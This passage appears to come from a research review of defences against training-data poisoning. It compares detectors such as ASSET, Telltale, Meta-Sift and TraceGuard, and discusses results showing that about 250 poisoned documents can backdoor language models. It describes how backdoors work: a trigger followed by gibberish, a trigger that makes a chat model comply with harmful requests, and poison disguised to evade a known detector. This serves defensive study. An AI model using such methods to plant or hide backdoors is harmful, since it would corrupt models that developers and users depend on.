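The table gives averages over 19 attacks on CLIP-style pretraining, on fine-tuning of models that generate text about images, and on pretrained encoders. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption, and VDC uses existing vision-language models to check whether the two are consistent.

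| Filter | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Local density (Huang and colleagues) | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |

The result for local density contradicts Huang and colleagues' tests. On the ordinary patch attack, local density caught 4.8% of the poison and flagged 5.0% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. A difference in set-up may explain this. TraceGuard assumes a defender who can't train on the suspect data. If the local density scores used embeddings from an encoder that had never learned the trigger, there would be no reason to expect the poisoned images to lie far from clean ones. If the set-up doesn't explain the contradiction, one of the two papers must be wrong about the method.

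TraceGuard failed against some attacks despite its high average. It caught 91.3% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after retraining. It also missed the poison from BadCLIP++ at all four poison ratios tested below 5%, which matters more for web data because it casts doubt on how TraceGuard would do against that attack at 0.01%. The experiments again used planted poison, and the largest datasets on which Li and colleagues timed the method had about 600,000 pairs. Neither comparison of image-text detectors includes ASSET.

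### Why a fixed number of documents is enough

Researchers long assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker must control a certain percentage of its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text and ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

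Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, rose by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, with increases above 200, but did not work with 100. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after training on the same number of poisoned documents.

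The poisoned share of the training text therefore shrinks as models grow. If n poisoned documents contain t tokens each and the model has N parameters, that share is nt / (20N). The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
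| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attacker's work stays the same, while the defender has over 20 times as much text to search. Suppose the largest dataset had 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag 260,000 of them, so even if it found all the poison, only about one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

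The result suggests that a detector might stop the attack without catching every poisoned document. Catching 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which were not enough for the attack to work. But an attacker could respond by planting more documents, and the ones a detector misses might be unusually effective.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed how many poisoned samples the attack needed. They did not test any detector, or whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch to German.

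### Searching text for poison

Published tests of detectors on language-model data use much smaller datasets than Souly and colleagues' experiments did. These tests also tend to involve fine-tuning. For example, the 2023 test of ASSET involved fine-tuning on film reviews and used a conspicuous trigger.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses poison that is harder to spot. Its attacker contributes examples to a shared fine-tuning set so they can extract private data from the resulting model. The examples look like ordinary questions and answers on the topic, with no harmful or garbled content. The paper mixed 100 of them with 5,040 benign examples from a set of mathematics problems and ran several anomaly detectors on the mixture. Each detector was set to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison. The paper also had a language model judge each example's quality.

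Most of these filters found no poisoned examples. The best, an anomaly detector called CVDD that used only the answers, had an F1 score of 0.378. If it flagged about 103 examples, its true positive rate was about 38% and its false positive rate about 1.3%. The defender had also been given the poison ratio, which at nearly 2% was thousands of times higher than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

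*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests whether knowing more about an attack helps the defender, using six defences that filter or alter fine-tuning text. In the basic setting, the defender suspects poisoning but doesn't know how the attack works or what it targets. In the "oracle" setting, the defender knows both and can tune a defence to the exact attack, for instance by comparing the poisoned dataset with a clean version of it. The paper concludes that poison can survive even in the oracle setting. If that holds for other attacks, better anomaly scores alone won't be enough, because the harmful signal may not be visible in any single example.

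In all of these tests, researchers plant poison in a dataset they have chosen. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, instead tracked text that opponents of AI had put on the web to interfere with training. Some of it comes from tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and some from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies crawlers with normal-looking text and code containing deliberate errors. The team found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training sets. They also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a finished pretraining dataset.

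Developers filter web data for quality before training, but not for poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces HalfLife, a method for measuring how much injected text remains after crawling, extraction and filtering. Zhang and colleagues tested the filtering step on code from Poison Fountain. Two-thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering procedure for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Treated as a poison detector, the procedure had a true positive rate of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%.

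The filters' results depend mainly on form. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed the filters for prose, but 91.9% did once Zhang and colleagues added a full stop to the end of each paragraph. The 564 documents in Common Crawl aren't comparable to the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, because the tools produce nonsense or errors of many kinds and do not try to pair one trigger with one response. The documents show that unwanted text can reach a training set, but they aren't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

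## Clean reference data, false alarms and attackers who know the detector

Most of the high detection rates in the preceding sections depend on favourable conditions that a company buying data from strangers can't count on. The defender often had 1,000 images known to be clean, the dataset did contain poison, and the attacker usually had not prepared for that detector.

### How many trusted images ASSET needs

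Pan and colleagues drew ASSET's base set at random from the test images of the same dataset. They then varied its size, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned.

| Trusted images | BadNets TPR | BadNets FPR | Blended TPR | Blended FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 1.04% | 100% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.55% | 100% | 0.00% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% | 0.22% | 100% | 0.00% |

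A base set of ten images, one for each class, was nearly enough for ASSET. It missed 45 BadNets images, above Pan and colleagues' failure threshold of 30, but with 100 base images it missed about 28. The test used two attacks that ASSET detects easily, so it doesn't show how small the base set could be for Narcissus.

The source of the trusted images matters more than their number. With 1,000 trusted images from CIFAR-100, ASSET still caught 98.6% of the BadNets images in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.81% of the clean ones. With images from STL-10, it caught 87.3% and flagged 3.21%, even though STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 shares none. But CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain small images from the same original collection, so ASSET may be more sensitive to how the images were collected and resized than to what they show.

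With German traffic signs as the base set, ASSET had a true positive rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%. Clean photographs of birds and trucks look nothing like traffic signs, so lowering the loss on the signs no longer cancels the rise in loss on clean suspect images. This explains the false alarms, but not why ASSET missed every poisoned image.

The exact figures are also hard to reconcile with ASSET's rule for flagging images. The rule fits a Gaussian to the half of the dataset with the lowest losses, and at 5% poison at least 90% of that half is clean. Unless the losses are enormous, a Gaussian can't have nearly all the points it was fitted to in its far tails. The figures probably mean only that the method broke down completely.

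### Poison among the trusted images

Pan and colleagues also put BadNets images into the base set.

| Poisoned images among 1,000 trusted ones | TPR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 0.16% |

With ten poisoned images in the base set, ASSET found 4 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the training data. This is probably because every pass over the base set trains the network to give the trigger a low loss, which counteracts the step that raises it. Even one poisoned image in the base set may let the backdoor survive retraining. With one, ASSET's detection rate was 85.4%, the same as ABL's on this attack in the main comparison, and ABL's backdoor success rate after retraining was still 88.6%.

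A defender therefore can't create a base set by sampling randomly from the suspect data. At a poison ratio of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain about 50 poisoned ones, and even at 1%, about ten.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, found the same weakness in five other defences. Some of them also worked on ASSET and Narcissus. Only the first defence in the table looks for poisoned samples. The others detect backdoored models, repair them, or train models despite wrong labels.

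| Defence | Measure | Clean base set | Bad samples added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | share of poison found | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD | AUC for backdoored models | 99.9% | 10 in 1,000 | 62.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | ASR after repair | 18.8% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.7% |
| I-BAU | ASR after repair | 12.6% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | accuracy | 91.2% | 20 in 100 | 81.8% |

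Some methods are less sensitive. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in its "clean" set were poisoned, probably because it uses that set only to estimate how images of the same class vary.

### Checking images by hand

An obvious way to get a clean base set is to have people inspect the data. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which were poisoned. The study covered 16 attacks, with three experts for each.

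The experts missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average when the attack changed both the image and its label. When the attack changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, which is hardly better than picking images at random. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

If a defender built the base set from the images such an expert accepts, it would contain about 11 poisoned images and 818 clean ones after a dirty-label attack. That is 1.3% poisoned, above the 1% that defeated ASSET. After a clean-label attack, about 9.5% of the base set would be poisoned, almost the same as before the inspection. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, though, and people might do better with larger ones.

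Outlier scores don't reliably select clean images either. Zeng and colleagues used each of five scores to pick the 100 least suspicious images in each class. When Narcissus had poisoned a tenth of the target class, a random choice would contain 90 clean images on average. Spectral Signatures' score gave 94. A rule that treats images with low early losses as suspicious gave 82, which fits the finding that Narcissus images have high losses early in training.

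The worst of the five reconstructed a typical image of each class from a model trained on the poisoned data and kept the images closest to that reconstruction. All 100 images it chose from the target class were poisoned. The reconstruction probably resembled the Narcissus trigger more than it did the real objects, because the trigger is such strong evidence for its class.

### How Meta-Sift selects a clean subset

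A base set is small, so Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, can skip most of the clean images as long as it doesn't choose poisoned ones. It assumes that a model trained on the clean part of a dataset will do badly on the poisoned part.

Let B be the part of the data used for training, and θ(B) the weights that result. Meta-Sift looks for the B that maximises

Σ L(f(x; θ(B)), y),

where the sum runs over the samples outside B. B must contain the same number of samples from each class and at least half the dataset, since the method assumes that most samples are clean.

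Suppose some stop signs have stickers and are labeled "speed limit". A model that has never seen the sticker might give that label a probability of 0.01, a loss of 4.6 per sign. If half of the stickered signs are in B, the model learns to associate the sticker with that label, and its loss on the other half falls almost to zero. The total loss is therefore highest when all the stickered signs are outside B.

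Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

1. Train a model on all the suspect data for one epoch.
2. Give each image in a batch a weight between 0 and 1. A small network with 100 nodes computes the weight from the image's loss, and a high weight means that the image belongs in B.
3. Take a trial training step using these weights. Measure the new model's loss on the batch, multiplying each image's loss by 1 minus its weight.
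4. Adjust the small network to make that total larger, then take the training step again with the new weights.
5. Repeat the procedure with several random seeds, apply the resulting networks to randomly perturbed copies of the images, and combine the weights. Choose the images with the highest weights in each class.

Meta-Sift stops early in each run, while most weights are still high, so that the training part remains the majority.

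Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift in twelve attack settings on four datasets. They report that it can choose a poison-free base set under a wide range of attacks, and that defences using its chosen images did as well as, or better than, the same defences using randomly selected clean images. Because the chosen images come from the suspect dataset itself, they avoid the mismatch that made traffic signs useless to ASSET.

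The expectation behind Meta-Sift is easier to defend for dirty-label attacks than for Narcissus. A model trained on ordinary bird pictures would not obviously give a high loss to a bird picture with extra bird-like features. But Gao and colleagues recorded high losses for Narcissus images during training, which suggests that such pictures are harder to classify than this reasoning implies.

### What Telltale assumes instead

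Telltale needs no trusted images, but it assumes that the transformed loss curves of clean samples in the suspect data form one dense group and that those of poisoned samples fall outside it. Clean samples must also be the majority, because group size is the method's only basis for choosing which group to delete. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale at poison ratios of 0.05% to 5%, whereas Pan and colleagues tested ASSET at ratios up to 50%.

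The method also needs training to continue for a while after the loss levels off, but it can still work with fine-tuning. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained VGG16 for 30 epochs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 250 of them poisoned, Telltale detected 99.5% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.51% of the clean ones.

Its clustering depends on a fixed radius within which it counts neighbours. Gao and colleagues used the same radius throughout, so their good results on sound and text are some evidence that the radius isn't specific to one dataset. A defender with no poisoned examples could not directly check whether it suits new data.

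### False alarms on a clean dataset

Most datasets contain no backdoor, so a detector's behaviour on clean data matters at least as much as its behaviour under attack. Gao and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and confusion training on CIFAR-10 in three situations. The partial backdoor poisoned 2% of the images, and another 4% carried the trigger but kept their correct labels.

| Detector | Narcissus, TPR / FPR | Partial backdoor, TPR / FPR | No poison, FPR |
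|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7% / 1.46% | 73.4% / 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Confusion training | 12.0% / 8.31% | 96.8% / 2.35% | 6.59% |
| Telltale | 95.5% / 0.61% | 97.6% / 0.45% | 1.24% |

On the unpoisoned dataset, ASSET flagged about 18,500 of the 50,000 images, confusion training about 3,300 and Telltale 620. Gao and colleagues point out that a data company acting on such false alarms might accuse honest contributors and lose a large part of its data. Confusion training flags images only in classes it identifies as likely targets, so it must have wrongly identified at least one class.

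None of the three returned an empty list, which was the right answer. Even with Telltale's shorter list, the company couldn't tell whether an attack had taken place. In the earlier test with 1% BadNets poison, Telltale flagged slightly fewer images than it did here, about 580, and most of them were poisoned. Since the number of flagged images doesn't show whether there was an attack, someone would have to look for a common pattern among them.

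The correctly labelled images that carry the trigger can explain only a small part of ASSET's 37.5% false-alarm rate on the partial backdoor. ASSET might flag them because they too look unlike the base set, but there were only about 2,000 of them. Even if Gao and colleagues counted every one as a false alarm, these images would account for about four percentage points of the rate.

The false alarms on clean data may result from how ASSET's algorithm works, although neither team tested this explanation. Even when a batch contains no poison, the inner loop can select the batch's most unusual clean images, and the outer loop then raises their loss. Without a trigger to respond to, the network can raise that loss only by learning rare features of clean images or memorising individual ones.

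The final threshold makes this problem worse. ASSET fits it to the half of the dataset with the lowest losses, so if training has spread the losses of clean images widely, many in the other half will have losses far above it. A false positive rate of 37% means that ASSET flagged the equivalent of about three-quarters of that other half. Pan and colleagues measured almost the same rate, 37.3%, when they removed the inner loop and ran ASSET on BadNets at 5% poison. In both cases, ASSET may have raised the loss of clean images because it had no clear group of poisoned images whose loss it could raise instead.

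The Narcissus test counts against this explanation. Only 25 images were poisoned, so most batches contained no poison, yet ASSET flagged just 1.46% of the clean images. Removing those 25 images must therefore cause the rise from 1.46% to 37%. Perhaps a few poisoned images are enough to give the network a consistent feature for raising the loss, so it relies less on memorising. Tests with five or ten poisoned images would help settle this.

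The comparison comes from the developers of a competing detector, who give no details of how they configured ASSET. Some of its results agree with other evidence. ASSET's detection rate on Narcissus is close to the 92.0% that its own developers reported, though its false positive rate is about four times the rate they reported, and confusion training failed on Narcissus in both studies. *RPP* also found high false positive rates for ASSET, but its datasets had unequal classes and the paper was also promoting its own detector. An independent test of ASSET on ordinary clean data would be more convincing than either.

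### Attackers who know how ASSET works

Pan and colleagues tested ASSET against two attackers. Both knew its procedure, the suspect dataset and the base set. One also knew the architecture of every network the defender would use. The other did not, and prepared the attack with a ResNet-18 while the defender used a VGG-16. Each attacker trained a copy of the detector and altered each poisoned image so that the copy gave it a low loss. The defender then trained ASSET from scratch on the altered data.

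The last two columns are for the attacker who knew the architectures.

| Attack | TPR, ordinary attack | TPR, architectures unknown | TPR, architectures known | ASR, no defence | ASR after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 99.7% | 60.6% | 93.1% | 58.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| WaNet | 90.7% | 83.4% | 65.3% | 41.2% | 11.4% |
| ISSBA | 95.6% | 90.6% | 80.6% | 84.1% | 22.5% |
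| Label Consistent | 96.2% | 98.6% | 41.4% | 95.6% | 20.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | 96.6% | 96.4% | 85.4% | 34.2% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus | 92.0% | 100% | 36.0% | 25.3% | 5.5% |

Knowing the architectures lowered ASSET's average detection rate from 95.8% to 66.8%. By the paper's 20% standard, three of the seven attacks got through.

Disguising the poison also weakened some of the backdoors. Without any defence, Narcissus succeeded 99.7% of the time undisguised and 25.3% of the time disguised. ASSET found only 9 of the 25 poisoned images, so much of the low success rate after filtering is due to the disguise. BadNets remained mostly effective when disguised and was the only attack to succeed more than half the time after filtering.

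Against the attacker who didn't know the architectures, ASSET's average detection rate was 95.5%, and no attack succeeded more than 8.7% of the time after filtering. The false positive rate was below 5% for every attack except Sleeper Agent, where it was 47.1%. If that figure is correct, ASSET deleted nearly half of the clean images in that case.

Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret greatly reduces the risk. But they tried only one pair of networks, and an attacker who expects secrecy could prepare for several common designs at once. The attacker in their tests also optimised against a detector trained on the original poison and didn't anticipate how ASSET would change when the defender retrained it. In other respects, this attacker was unrealistically well informed, because someone who contributes a few images would rarely see the whole dataset and the base set.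 All the tests used supervised training from scratch, so they provide little evidence about attacks on ASSET in self-supervised or transfer learning.

Pan and colleagues also used the flagged images for unlearning, raising the final model's loss on them much as ABL does. This reduced every disguised attack's success rate to 3.2% or less. How much accuracy the model loses depends on how many clean images are flagged by mistake. With the Label Consistent attack, ASSET had flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them cut the model's accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%.

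### Telltale's adaptive test

Telltale's developers did not run an equivalent test. Telltale caught 95.3% of the poison in a test with the adaptive blend attack, but that attack hides poison among a model's embeddings, which Telltale doesn't search. In the same test, confusion training caught 93.5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 4.90% of the clean images, while ASSET caught 65.3% and wrongly flagged 24.6%.

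ASSET's result shows that an attack can weaken a detector it was not designed to evade. To evade Telltale, an attacker would have to make the loss curves of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones, which requires predicting how losses fluctuate late in a training run that someone else controls. That may be difficult, but an attacker with the right architectures partly managed to predict ASSET's losses, which also looks difficult.

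### Whether a universal detector can exist

Better methods might avoid the failures above. Pan and colleagues support this possibility with Le Cam's bound, which implies that a perfect detector exists if clean data never contains anything that looks like the poison. But *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that, without assumptions about the data, a backdoor trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature.

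That paper's argument rests on examples. In one, an attacker pastes realistic hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures tends to classify other things with hats as cats. The altered pictures are plausible photographs with correct labels, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them. In another example, nobody alters the training data. Because of ImageNet's photographs of tennis balls, a model trained on it classifies a different picture as "tennis ball" when someone adds a small ball to it. Deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10.

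A simple argument supports this conclusion, though the examples don't amount to a formal impossibility theorem. Suppose a dataset contains 100 photos of cats in hats, which might come from an attacker or from owners who dress up their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, any detector that sees only the files must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one.

Le Cam's bound is consistent with this. If an attacker's samples have exactly the same distribution as natural ones, the total variation distance is 0, and the bound gives an average error of one half, the same as guessing. Pan and colleagues assume that real poison always differs from clean data, while the hats are meant to show that it need not.

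When poison is rare, most of a detector's alarms may be false even if poisoned and clean data differ greatly. Suppose 1% of clean cat pictures contain a hat, every poisoned one does, and the pictures are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is then 0.99, and the best detector flags every picture with a hat, catching all the poison and 1% of the clean pictures. Its error is only 0.5% by Le Cam's average, which gives missed poison and false alarms equal weight however rare the poison is. But if 100 out of 100,000 cat pictures are poisoned, the detector also flags 999 clean ones, so only about one in eleven flagged pictures is poisoned.

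A base set gives the detector examples of natural data, which is part of the information that *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues detection requires. This is consistent with the sharp drop in ASSET's performance when its base set came from the wrong source or contained the trigger.

The paper also proposes an assumption of its own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. For a feature φ, let g(k) be a model's average output for the labelled class on samples with that feature, when exactly k such samples are in the training set. The strength of the feature is

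s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

or how much one more example helps. A successful backdoor must have a high strength at some k, because the model ignores the trigger when k is 0 and obeys it by the end. If some natural feature were stronger, the paper argues, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the trigger.

To measure strength without knowing the features, the method trains many models on random subsets of the data. It then fits a linear rule that predicts a model's output on one sample based on which other samples the model was trained on. The paper proves that the poisoned samples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if this rule is accurate enough and the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a sufficient margin. Solving the problem exactly is impractical and requires knowing the number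 of poisoned samples, so the method uses an approximate search over several possible numbers.

The assumptions seemed to hold in seven of eight tests on CIFAR-10. They failed in one where 5% of the images were poisoned. Each model was trained on half the dataset, the usual subset size, which still contained enough poisoned images for the models to fully learn the trigger. Adding another poisoned image therefore made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the dataset fixed this.

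The method then deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores, or 20% in the test that had failed. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images in all eight tests. In the first test, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, compared with 31.0% for Spectral Signatures. However, computing the scores required training 100,000 small networks for each test.

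A dataset with no poison also has a strongest feature, but it is a natural one, such as cats wearing hats. The method would still delete a tenth of the images, starting with those that share this feature.
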